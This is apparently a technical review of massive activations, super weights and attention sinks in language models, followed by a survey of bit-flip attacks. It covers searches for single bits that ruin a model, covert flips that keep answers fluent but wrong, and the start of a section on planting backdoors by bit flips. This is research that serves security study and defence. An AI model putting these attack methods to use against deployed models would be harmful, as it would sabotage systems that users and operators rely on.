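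Attention sinks plausibly let a head do almost nothing when no earlier token is relevant. The head's attention shares must still sum to one, but sink tokens tend to have very small value vectors, so attending to them adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) lists this among the common explanations for sinks.

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and three co-authors gave an early version of this idea. They described massive activations as implicit attention biases, constants that the model supplies to its own attention heads whatever the input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) recounts that models given explicit, trainable biases never developed massive activations. The super weight explains where the huge value comes from, which the 2024 account didn't.

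### Restoring the activation without the weight

Yu and colleagues tested the first link in this chain by zeroing the super weight of Llama-7B and measuring the super activation, which shrank by 75%, compared with more than 99.9% in the invented example. Other weights evidently supply about a quarter of the real value, so the single product is a good but inexact approximation.

They then left the weight at zero and restored the super activation in the layer where it first appears. If the weight mattered only because it creates this activation, the model should have recovered completely.

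| Llama-7B | Intact | Super weight zeroed | Zeroed, activation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 73.51 | 0.52 | 12.79 |
| SciQ | 94.60 | 39.40 | 61.70 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29 | 39.60 | 54.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81 | 19.80 | 26.60 |
| PIQA | 78.67 | 59.90 | 67.95 |
| HellaSwag | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.93 |
| Winogrande | 70.01 | 56.12 | 70.01 |
| Average accuracy | 70.11 | 35.14 | 50.09 |
| Perplexity, WikiText-2 | 5.67 | 1,211 | 721 |

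Yu and colleagues estimate that restoring the super activation recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy, and they conclude that the super activation is only part of the explanation. That figure may be too high. The restored model's scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which is odd and may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the restored model falls far short of the intact one and recovers only 31% of the lost accuracy.

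Perplexity recovered even less. Restoring the activation lowered it only to 721, and a model with a perplexity that high still can't write coherent text. Because perplexity is the exponential of an average, its values should be compared on a log scale, where restoring the activation repaired about 10% of the damage.

The rest of the damage could come from the other tokens. A super weight multiplies an entry of every token's vector. In the invented example, it adds 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 to an ordinary token, in a channel where all the other weights together add about 0.1. Removing it would therefore disturb every token slightly. It may also have erased massive activations at full stops and line breaks, which restoring a single value would not bring back. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

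### Why some models survive the loss of one weight

Normalisation also helps explain why some models tolerate the loss of any one weight. Suppose four channels hold 300 each instead of one channel holding 600. The root mean square is again 9.4. Zeroing the single channel of 600 would lower it to 1, but zeroing one of the four lowers it only to 8.2, and later layers still receive much the same input.

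McClendon and colleagues measured this kind of redundancy in Pythia-410m, a small model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Partway through training, removing one of the three largest channels lowered the share of attention going to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B seem to be a similar case.

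### What the feed-forward block amplifies

Several teams have tried to say exactly what makes a feed-forward block produce a massive activation. Sun and colleagues start from the observation that, for the affected tokens in Llama-2-7B, SiLU changes the gate's output very little. If one ignores it, each output of the block is a sum of products of two linear functions of the input, which makes it a quadratic function. Write h for the normalised input. For the channels that hold massive activations, one term dwarfs the rest:

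Y_j ≈ λ_j (s · h)²

where s is a fixed direction and λ_j is a very large constant. They call the block a directional quadratic amplifier. A token that lies twice as far along s gets four times the output, so a moderate difference between tokens becomes an enormous one. The affected channels share nearly the same s, which explains why they become large together and in almost fixed proportions.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, had already approached the problem by approximating each layer with a matrix. In their models, the matrix's leading singular direction, which is the direction it stretches most, predicted the sudden growth of a token's vector. Negative eigenvalues of a later layer's matrix explained the sudden shrinkage. A matrix can't represent the squaring, but in this account, too, a layer amplifies one particular direction.

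In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrow the direction down to a single input channel. In Llama-3.2-1B, one channel of the feed-forward block's input was 8.8 for the first token, while every other channel was below 2 in absolute value. They then fed the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved a vector's largest value into this channel, but not when they moved it into either of two other channels. They found such a channel in all six models they examined, which had from 1 to 32 billion weights.

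Mao and colleagues also dispute Sun and colleagues' assumption that SiLU barely changes the gate's output. They compared the output before and after SiLU by cosine similarity and ratio of lengths, both of which would be 1 if SiLU did nothing. The values were 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama-2-7B but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they conclude that the assumption roughly holds in only one of the six models. That count depends on the cutoff, since an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 0.92 and 0.77.

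The two accounts are closer than this dispute suggests. In Mao and colleagues' derivation, the output also grows with the square of the input channel once that channel is large enough. Large positive gate values pass through nearly unchanged in both accounts. The main difference is that in Mao and colleagues' derivation, entries with large negative gate values drop out because SiLU sends them to zero. So the assumption doesn't describe the whole block in most models, but the output still grows quadratically.

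These accounts explain how the large value arises. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) study what it does. They propose that large activations let a model adjust the size of its other activations, as when the 600 in the earlier example shrank the other entries from 1 to 0.1, and they call this outlier-driven rescaling. Much of their evidence comes from channels that are large for nearly all tokens, not just the first. In one of their models, the learned constant that multiplies each channel after normalisation is close to 1 for most channels but falls as low as 0.004 for the channel with the persistent outlier. The large value therefore shrinks the others during normalisation, and the small constant then removes most of the large value itself.

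### Whether super weights create attention sinks

Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks persisted after they removed a super weight, although the model no longer worked. They had expected the removal to weaken the sinks, as it should if massive activations support them.

Other experiments suggest that massive activations and attention sinks are linked. The three super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B build up its massive activation step by step. When Su and colleagues removed these experts, the massive activations disappeared and the attention sinks collapsed. Mao and colleagues changed only the gating channel of the first token in Llama-3.2-1B. With the channel at its normal value, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer, averaged over all heads and tokens. When they made the channel sufficiently negative, the massive activations vanished and the share fell to 46%.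 This drop is larger than it sounds because every token can attend to the first one. In a ten-token sentence, the first token would receive 29% even if every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to.

Much of the disagreement may come from how much of the massive activation each experiment left in place. Su and colleagues eliminated it, while Yu and colleagues left about a quarter. In the earlier example, a quarter of 600 is 150, and two otherwise unrelated tokens with 150 in the same channel still have a cosine similarity of 0.85 after normalisation. Their keys would stay fairly constant, so the sink could well survive. Nobody in this dispute has tested this explanation by removing the activation in steps from the same model.

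The relationship between massive activations and attention sinks also depends on the type of model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations first appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and together with it in Llama. This timing is compatible with massive activations causing sinks, but doesn't prove that they do. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to three interacting parts, including a learned query bias that Llama models lack, and concludes that sinks have no single universal mechanism.

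A token normally averages the value vectors of many earlier tokens, and averaging n independent numbers divides their variance by n. The first token has no earlier tokens to average, so its vector varies much more from text to text. When Li and colleagues stopped a later token in Llama-2-7B from attending to anything before it, that token became a new sink. Amplifying the token's deviations from the average had the same effect, but enlarging its whole vector did not, so a large vector alone is unlikely to be the cause.

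The strongest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained a series of Llama-style models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Each model had 7 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
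| The same, but normalising only queries and keys on the way in | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A trainable, input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Three of the changes shrank the massive activations but left the sinks in place. The last change made sinks rare, while the largest activation grew tenfold. So neither effect requires the other, although a standard model may learn to use massive activations to make its sinks. The result for gated heads also supports the idea that a sink lets a head do nothing, since heads that could turn down their own output rarely formed sinks.

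If Llama-7B's sinks survive the removal of the super weight, something else must ruin its text. Heads that attend to the sink token normally add almost nothing to later tokens, but removing the super weight may change this. When the value in the large channel is 150 instead of 600, normalisation leaves the sink token's other entries nearly four times larger than before. Heads that still attend to it would then copy its content into every later token. This would fit both the surviving sinks and the gibberish, but none of these experiments tests it.

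### How training produces the outliers

It isn't obvious why training creates such extreme values, because layers work on normalised vectors. Once an activation dominates its token's vector, making it larger hardly changes what the next layer computes. Chen and colleagues therefore look at the gradients, which an algorithm computes during training by working backwards through the network. Each number's gradient measures how the model's error would change if that number changed.

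Attention carries these gradients backwards in the same proportions as it carries values forwards. Let a_ts be the share of attention that token t gives to token s, and g_t the gradient at the attention output for token t. The gradient for the value vector of token s is

Σ_t a_ts · g_t.

Suppose 2,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token. If their gradients all point the same way, the sum that reaches the first token is 1,000 times as large as one of them. If they point in random directions, the sum is about 22 times as large. Chen and colleagues call this concentration of gradient on the first token a gradient sink. In the models they measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

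A massive activation can reduce this pressure. When a gradient passes back through RMSNorm, RMSNorm divides it by roughly the root mean square of the token's vector. In the earlier example that value is 9.4, so the gradient reaching earlier layers is about a ninth of what it would be without the massive activation. In this account, the massive activation dampens gradients during training and remains in the finished model.

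If this account is right, weakening the gradient in some other way should shrink the massive activations but leave the sinks in place. Chen and colleagues tested this by training models with an extra step that scales down short value vectors, which sink tokens usually have, along with their gradients. In a 0.3-billion-weight model, the first token's typical gradient fell from about 40 times the average of the other early tokens to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank and the sinks remained. They got a similar result in a control model where they altered only the gradients and left the forward calculation unchanged. The control is more convincing because it rules out any direct effect of smaller value vectors. However, the largest model tested had only 1 billion weights, and all the models were dense and similar to Llama.

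The damping explains why large activations are useful, and McClendon and colleagues find that weight decay stops them growing. Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A massive activation grows as long as the updates that strengthen the weights that produce it exceed this shrinkage. In their 51-million-weight model, the activation's peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay halved the peak. Without decay, the activation never peaked during the run. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect in their 7-billion-weight model, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

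The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. The raw gradients supporting the large channels were about a hundred times too weak to counteract weight decay. AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a tiny but steady gradient can still produce a sizeable update. After this division, the gradients' support for the large channels exceeded the decay. McClendon and colleagues also cite a 1.4-billion-weight model that had none of the usual outliers, which Park and colleagues trained in 2025 on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser.

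Which channels become large depends on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no top-three channel in common. In the main run, the final top three channels were already the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. This is consistent with the finding that super weights stay in the same positions after instruction tuning.

Longer training also concentrated the outliers. In Pythia-410m, the three largest channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training. If other models behave the same way, long training may make them depend on fewer channels and perhaps on fewer weights. McClendon and colleagues couldn't explain why some of the early large channels survive and others fade. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues explain why so much of an activation depends on one weight.

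### Whether models need such outliers

Removing massive activations does great harm once a model has come to depend on them, but a model doesn't have to develop them. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, four changes each cut the largest activation by at least 86% without worsening perplexity. They conclude that massive activations are a by-product of the usual design.

When Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-weight models, capping activations at 1,000 during training slightly raised the final error, and capping them at 100 made training fail. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function of each entry raised the error by 0.259, which corresponds to about 30% higher perplexity, although the same kind of change did no harm in Sun and colleagues' model. Qiu calls these outliers essential in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a talk at the ICML conference in 2026.

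The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain the conflict. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate of 0.0043, but the version without normalisation was stable only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues trained all their designs at 0.0003, so the version without normalisation was not at the same disadvantage. If so, the outliers help a model train quickly and stably, but a model trained at a lower rate can do without them. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the teams also used different model sizes and data.

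Qiu and colleagues found that a model can do well with much smaller outliers if it has another way to rescale its activations. They added small trainable gates to the attention and normalisation steps of their standard 2-billion-weight model. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 430, and the final error fell slightly, from 1.964 to 1.951. They also gated the normalisation steps of a mixture-of-experts model with about 24 billion weights that already had gated attention, which raised its average test score from 52.71 to 54.79.

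Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in two released models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. GPT-OSS has a trainable sink for each attention head. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and its largest activation is only 38.5. Both models still have some channels with consistently larger activations than the rest.

Models without massive activations may still have super weights. Sun, Qiu, Chen and their colleagues measured their redesigned models' activations, perplexity and test scores, but did not test them by deleting individual weights. These models lack the best-understood route by which one weight can ruin a model, but there may be others, since restoring the super activation repaired less than half of the damage in Llama-7B.

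## Bit flips that ruin a model: chosen flips and random ones

Zeroing a super weight harms a model by removing a number it depends on, but a bit flip can do harm even where the original number hardly mattered, because it puts a wrong number in its place.

Research on such flips began with image classifiers, and its results went against an older belief that networks lose accuracy gradually as damage grows. Hong (2020), in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, traces this belief to Yann LeCun's "Optimal Brain Damage" of 1990, which showed that one could remove 60% of a network's parameters without hurting its performance. Later methods removed up to 90%.

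In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested 19 image classifiers built from six designs for three tasks. Most had at least one parameter in which flipping one particular bit removed more than 90% of the model's accuracy. The networks stored their weights as floating-point numbers, and the damaging flips were in the exponent bits.

Integer storage has no exponent bits, but a handful of flips can still ruin a classifier. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, studied ResNet-18, whose weights took up 93 million bits, or about eight per weight. Flipping 13 bits chosen by their search lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

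### Chosen flips in language models

Methods for finding damaging bits require different amounts of information. One version of the search in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses only the stored weights, and the other also uses a single pass of random input through the model. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses the weights and gradients computed from 200 sample questions. Both methods require read access to the whole model, which anyone has if the model is open-weight.

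| Search | Model | Storage | Flips | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | bfloat16 | 1 | MMLU | 68% → 0% |
| | Qwen3-14B | bfloat16 | 1 | MMLU | 77% → 0% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 8-bit integer | 1 | MMLU | 79% → 8% |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 8-bit integer | 5 | MMLU | 64% → 4% |
| Galil and colleagues, weights only | Qwen3-30B-A3B | floating point | 2 | MATH-500 | 78% → 0% |
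| | Qwen3-4B | floating point | 14 | MATH-500 | 86% → 0% |
| | Nemotron Nano 8B | floating point | 32 | MATH-500 | 94% → 0% |

Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept the new value within the range of the other weights in its layer, so their results don't depend on making a weight abnormally large. They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In bfloat16, a single flip lowered each model's score to 0% on both MMLU and SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

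These scores are well below chance, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2. Guo and colleagues mark an answer correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so the damaged models had almost certainly stopped giving any of the permitted answers.

Flips found using MMLU also reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to 0% on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two models scored 32% and 41% on ARC-Easy, probably because a broken model can often still rank listed options.

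The figures are the best of three runs, and Guo and colleagues scored each flip on only 100 questions. Picking the best result would exaggerate a small effect, but it can't explain a drop from 70 correct answers out of 100 to none.

Many models had more than one such bit. The search, which kept 100 candidates at a time, found 52 flips in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could each push MMLU accuracy below chance on its own, compared with 40 in Qwen3-14B and 8 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the Llama model, many of these bits were in one early down-projection, the kind of matrix that holds super weights. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, the search still found 18 such flips, mostly in the down-projection of a neighbouring layer.

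Damaging bits were rarer in models stored as integers. When only the 8-bit weights could change, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the search usually found one or two such bits. It found none in Gemma-3-12B on either test. A model stored in eight bits usually keeps some small sets of numbers, such as normalisation constants, in a 16-bit format. When the search could also change these, it succeeded in every case.

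Galil and colleagues flipped only sign bits in their main experiments. Two such flips were enough to ruin the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which then repeated one sentence about helping with the solution. The two weights were in the down-projections of experts in different early layers. The flips probably hit two of the three super experts that Su and colleagues had found in the model, though Galil and colleagues don't make the comparison.

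The other two models took more flips to break. With one pass of random input to guide the search, Qwen3-4B lost 95% of its accuracy after 4 flips instead of 14, and Nemotron Nano lost all of its accuracy after 17 instead of 32. Each score comes from 50 problems, which is enough to show a fall to zero.

Failing to find damaging bits in a model is weak evidence that it has none. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model still scored 94% on SST-2 after 500 sign flips. When they searched the same model and allowed flips of any bit, they found more than 70 single flips that each pushed it below chance.

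The evidence from Yan and colleagues is harder to interpret. They studied Qwen and DeepSeek models in the .gguf format, a common file type for running language models on ordinary computers, and say that one flip is enough to cause each of their three kinds of failure. But they also describe units of 500 flips in their set-up, so it isn't clear which results come from a single flip. They also attribute the same figure to the output layer in the text and to the feed-forward blocks in a table. Some of their flips damaged the file's header or metadata rather than the network itself, and left the model unable to run.

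Yan and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more fragile, because 5,000 flips left a 1.5-billion-weight model with an accuracy of 0.048 and a 70-billion-weight model with 0.584. The comparison favours the larger model, which has about 47 times as many weights, so the same number of flips affects a much smaller share of them. In the other studies, larger models were not clearly more resistant to chosen flips. Galil and colleagues found no clear relation between size and damage in five families of image classifiers, and Guo and colleagues found more damaging bits in Qwen3-14B than in Qwen3-4B.

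### Fifty flips that leave the text readable

A model that writes gibberish is easy to recognise as broken. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for bit flips that make a model's answers wrong but keep its text readable. The search needs access to the model's weights and gradients, along with as few as two simple questions. The table shows the effect of 50 flips on models with weights stored as 8-bit integers. GPT-4o rated how natural the answers sounded on a scale from 0 to 100.

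| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Naturalness on GSM8K | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.7% → 7.6% | 66.0 → 63.0 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 72.3% → 12.3% | 78.1 → 60.5 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 8.7% | 83.4 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% → 0.0% | 91.2 → 60.8 | 28.1 → 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 9.1% | 83.8 → 61.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

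Accuracy on two other tests, of reading comprehension and general knowledge, also fell to 13% or less in all five models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the loss on GSM8K occurred within the first 20 flips, or the first 40 when the model was in a 4-bit format.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues used an older search that aims only at damage. Fifty of its flips reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy to 0% on all three tests, with a naturalness score of 0 and a perplexity of about 550,000. When they removed the part of their own search that rewards fluency, the result was similar, with 0% accuracy, a naturalness score of 8.5 and a perplexity of 22,000. Their search therefore needed that part to produce readable errors. Keeping the errors readable may be why this study used dozens of flips where others needed one, since a single flip strong enough to change most answers is likely to disrupt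 the rest of the model's behavior too.

The naturalness scores overstate how normal the text is. GPT-4o assigned them under instructions to be very lenient and to ignore whether the content was correct or coherent. Meaningless text could still get 60 to 80 points if it contained recognisable phrases. All five damaged models had naturalness scores between 60 and 67 on GSM8K.

In the sample answers, the damaged Llama model gave Mauna Kea in Hawaii as the world's tallest mountain. When it was asked for the boiling point of water, its answer was that it was hoping for a simple answer, something like 0.7C. Its explanation of relativity was a grammatical sentence about some paragraphs being complicated. A user might take the first answer for an ordinary language model error, but the other two would look odd to anyone.

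### Five searches compared one bit at a time

Most of these studies flip several bits together or report only the most damaging one. Wang and colleagues instead took the top 64 bits from each of five searches and flipped each bit alone, restoring the model after each flip. The searches were the two versions by Galil and colleagues, the 2019 search by Rakin and colleagues, and two from 2025, AttentionBreaker and GDF. The table shows how many of each search's 64 bits raised perplexity to 1,000 or more.

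| Search | Information used | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and colleagues, first version | weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Galil and colleagues, second version | weights, random input | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| GDF | weights, sample text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rakin and colleagues | weights, sample text | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| AttentionBreaker | weights, sample text | 61 | 0 | 48 |

Across the three models, the searches proposed 960 flips, some of which may be duplicates. Only 188 of them raised perplexity to 100 or more. So about four out of five flips did no severe damage on their own, although a search had picked each one as promising.

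The information available to a search explains only part of the difference between the rows. The harm from a wrong weight depends on the activation it multiplies, and a search that uses only the weights has no information about activations. But GDF and the 2019 search also used sample text, 16 passages from Wikipedia, and they did little better on Llama-2-7B.

The test also puts some search methods at a disadvantage. Rakin and colleagues' search builds up a set of flips that work together, so its later choices may do little alone. Galil and colleagues designed theirs for floating-point weights, where flipping the sign bit changes a weight by twice its own size. In the 8-bit integers that Wang and colleagues used, the same flip changes every weight by 128 steps, so a ranking made for floating-point weights may not suit them. The zeros in the first row therefore don't contradict the collapse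 of Qwen3-30B-A3B after two flips.

Perplexity also does not reflect some of the damage. In Mistral-7B, only 6 of the 64 bits from the 2019 search raised perplexity to 1,000, but 44 of them cut the model's MMLU accuracy by at least half, as did 62 of AttentionBreaker's bits. In Llama-2-7B, almost none of the flips halved accuracy, but even a fall to chance would be a loss of less than half for that model.

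Gemma-2-2B resisted nearly all of its 320 flips. Only three raised perplexity to 1,000 or more, all from the 2019 search, and AttentionBreaker's bits, which were so damaging in the other two models, had no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models differ in their activation outliers, but they haven't tested this. Gemma 2's design may also help, because it normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how far one bad weight can push a channel. Guo and colleagues found no single damaging flip among the 8-bit weights of Gemma-3-12B, which fits this pattern. But that model's bfloat16 version had 22 such flips on MMLU, so the resistance doesn't extend to every storage format.

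### One answer to every question

Many of the damaged models gave the same answer to most questions. Wang and colleagues recorded the first token of each answer to 1,140 MMLU questions. On Llama-2-7B, 53 of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips made the model give the same first token for more than half of the questions, and 25 did so for at least 90%. This token was often a line break or blank space. For 60 of the 64 flips, at least 90% of the answers were not among the options A to D.

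Normalisation probably explains this. If a corrupted weight adds a large value to the same channel for every input, the normalised vectors for different questions become nearly identical, as they do for tokens that share a massive activation. The same token then gets the highest score each time.

A weaker disturbance would only shift the scores towards one answer. That may be what happened with the 2019 search on Llama-2-7B, where 18 flips each made one answer dominant, "A" for 16 of them. The model still chose among the four letters. A small constant shift towards "A" would be enough to change its answer on questions where it had been unsure, without lowering accuracy much.

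However, checking only for repeated answers can miss serious damage. On Mistral-7B, at least 31 of the flips chosen by the 2019 search cut accuracy by at least half without making any one answer dominant.

### The same bits in models that see

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by joining an image-processing network to an existing language model and training the combination further. Wang and colleagues tested nine of these, three built on each of their language models. They flipped the bits at the positions they had already found in those language models, without searching again.

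The damage carried over to vision-language models. In the three built on Llama-2-7B, 63 of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips raised perplexity to 1,000 or more, and all 64 cut accuracy on 300 questions about images by at least half. In those built on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of the 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half. The models built on Gemma-2-2B were again harder to damage. Only the 2019 search found bits that cut their accuracy by half, 5 or 6 out of 64.

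The apparent increase for the Llama models, from 1 flip in 64 to all 64, doesn't show that vision-language models are more fragile than the language models inside them, because the tests differ. The image questions are open-ended, so a broken model scores close to zero, whereas on MMLU it still gets about a quarter right by chance.

Further training had changed many weights in these models, so the same flip could change a weight by a different amount. The flips still worked, which suggests that the important positions had stayed the same. Su and colleagues found similar evidence in LLaVA-1.5, where a super weight kept its role after training on images.

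All of these faults were simulated. Wang and colleagues converted one matrix to 8-bit integers, changed a bit in software, and converted the matrix back to bfloat16 before running the model. They leave open whether anyone could cause the same flips in real memory. They also used one quantisation step for each whole matrix. With a separate step for each row or block, a flip usually changes the weight by less.

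### What random flips do

A search picked the bits in each of these experiments, so the results don't show how dangerous an accidental flip would be. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped bits at random. They stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, as 8-bit integers with a separate quantization step size for each row of a matrix. In each trial, every bit had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴ of flipping.

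That sounds like a low rate, but it produces a great many flips. The matrices they tested hold about 85 million weights of 8 bits each, so the expected number of flips in a trial is

85,000,000 × 8 × 0.0003 ≈ 204,000.

About an eighth of these, some 25,000, are in sign bits, where a flip does the most harm. Even so, perplexity stayed at or below 100 in 474 of 500 trials, compared with about 25 for the undamaged model. In the other 26 trials (5.2%), it went as high as 6,442.

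Liu and Chen then searched some representative failures for the flips responsible. They found single flips that reproduced the collapse with every other bit intact, so at least some of the 26 failures each came from one flip out of roughly 200,000.

If we assume this was true of all of them, we can estimate how many such bits the model has. Suppose K bits would each ruin the model alone. A trial leaves the model working only if none of them flips, which has probability (1 − 0.0003)^K. Setting this equal to the observed 94.8% gives a K of about 180, out of 680 million bits. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for four larger models that Liu and Chen tested at the same error rate.

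| Model | Flips per trial | Trials above perplexity 100 | Highest perplexity | Estimated ruinous bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 204,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 | 180 of 680 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 | 7 of 2.9 billion |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 | 3 of 7.8 billion |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 | 3 of 52 billion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 | 115 of 52 billion |

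The estimates for the middle three models are very rough because they rest on one or two failures each. Some of those failures barely passed the threshold and may have come from many small errors adding up. But the two 7-billion-weight models clearly differ. They received almost the same number of flips, and Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times as often as the other.

The estimate for Llama-2-7B seems to conflict with the comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which all 64 of AttentionBreaker's bits raised that model's perplexity to at least 100. If Liu and Chen's version had 64 such bits, about 19 of their 1,000 trials should have failed, but only one did. The step size probably explains most of the difference. Liu and Chen gave each row its own step, so a flip could move a weight only by about the size of the largest weight in its row, rather than the largest in the whole matrix. The number of ruinous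 bits therefore depends partly on how the model is stored.

Liu and Chen also confirmed one ruinous bit in each of three models. Flipping it raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.2 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B, and from 6.1 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. The corrupted weight multiplies the largest activation entering its layer in the two bigger models, and the second largest in OPT-125M. In one layer of OPT-125M, activations in the channel behind the failures they traced reach about 6, while those in neighbouring channels mostly stay within 0.2, so the same error in a weight does about 30 times as much harm in that channel.

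These three weights are in matrices that read from the residual stream, whereas a super weight is in a down-projection, which writes to it. A very large activation can therefore make a model fragile in two places. The model may depend on the weight that creates the activation, and the activation magnifies any error in the weights that later multiply it.

Liu and Chen used the 2019 search to choose which bits to flip, and between 2 and 18 flips were enough to push perplexity above 100 in each of eight models. With random flips, one of those models, Llama-2-7B, stayed below 100 in 999 of 1,000 trials after more than 15 million flips.

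The claim that "one bit is enough" refers to the worst bit in a model. Most of the language models that researchers have searched contain at least one bit that can ruin the output when flipped alone, and someone with full access to the weights can often find it. In 8-bit storage, flipping a typical bit is harmless. For OPT-125M, the estimated chance that a single random flip ruins the model is about 1 in 3.8 million, and the chance is lower for the larger models.

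### Where a random flip is not harmless

Floating-point weights are different because they have exponent bits. Galil and colleagues flipped sign bits at random in the first five layers of their three language models, and the models mostly kept working. Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 70% after 27 flips, Qwen3-4B scored 80% after 100, and Nemotron Nano scored 92% after 100. But one random flip of a top exponent bit reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. When they chose the weight, one such flip reduced each of the three models to 0%.

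One of the chosen flips was in an expert that handled only about 4% of the tokens. The model's answer was gibberish from the first token, even though the first several tokens of the answer never passed through that expert. Some of the question's tokens had passed through it, and attention carried their corrupted values into everything that followed. This helps explain how a random flip can ruin a mixture-of-experts model even though most tokens avoid the damaged part.

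In bfloat16, one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit. If most of these are as destructive as the one that Galil and colleagues flipped at random, a random flip in a bfloat16 model has up to about a 6% chance of ruining it, compared with one in millions for the 8-bit models. This estimate is very uncertain because they describe only one such result, but it is consistent with early work on image classifiers, in which Hong, Frigo and colleagues found that an attacker who knew nothing about the model could cut its accuracy by up to 99% with a single flip. Liu and Chen's random flips could not reveal this danger because they left out the floating-point numbers that an 8-bit model also stores, including the quantisation steps.

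## Bit flips that plant a hidden or chosen behaviour

Planting a backdoor with bit flips is harder than ruining a model, which many different wrong values can do. A backdoored model must still work on ordinary inputs and change its behaviour only when the trigger is present. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoored traffic-sign network that still reads speed limits correctly but reports a stop sign whenever a sign carries the attacker's pattern.

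Researchers measure the two requirements separately. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and papers usually report how many percentage points the flip lowers it.

A high attack success rate and unchanged benign accuracy are each easy to achieve alone. If the attacker's target is "stop sign", a broken classifier that gives every image that label has an attack success rate of 100%. Benign accuracy doesn't fall if the classifier is left untouched. The collapsed language models that began nearly every answer with the same token would also have a high attack success rate if the attacker had wanted that token, because any trigger would have seemed to work.

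An accurate classifier with no backdoor still has an attack success rate of about 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because about a tenth of the images belong to the target class.

### One flip in an image classifier

Li, Meng and colleagues tested their method, OneFlip, on full-precision image classifiers, which store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

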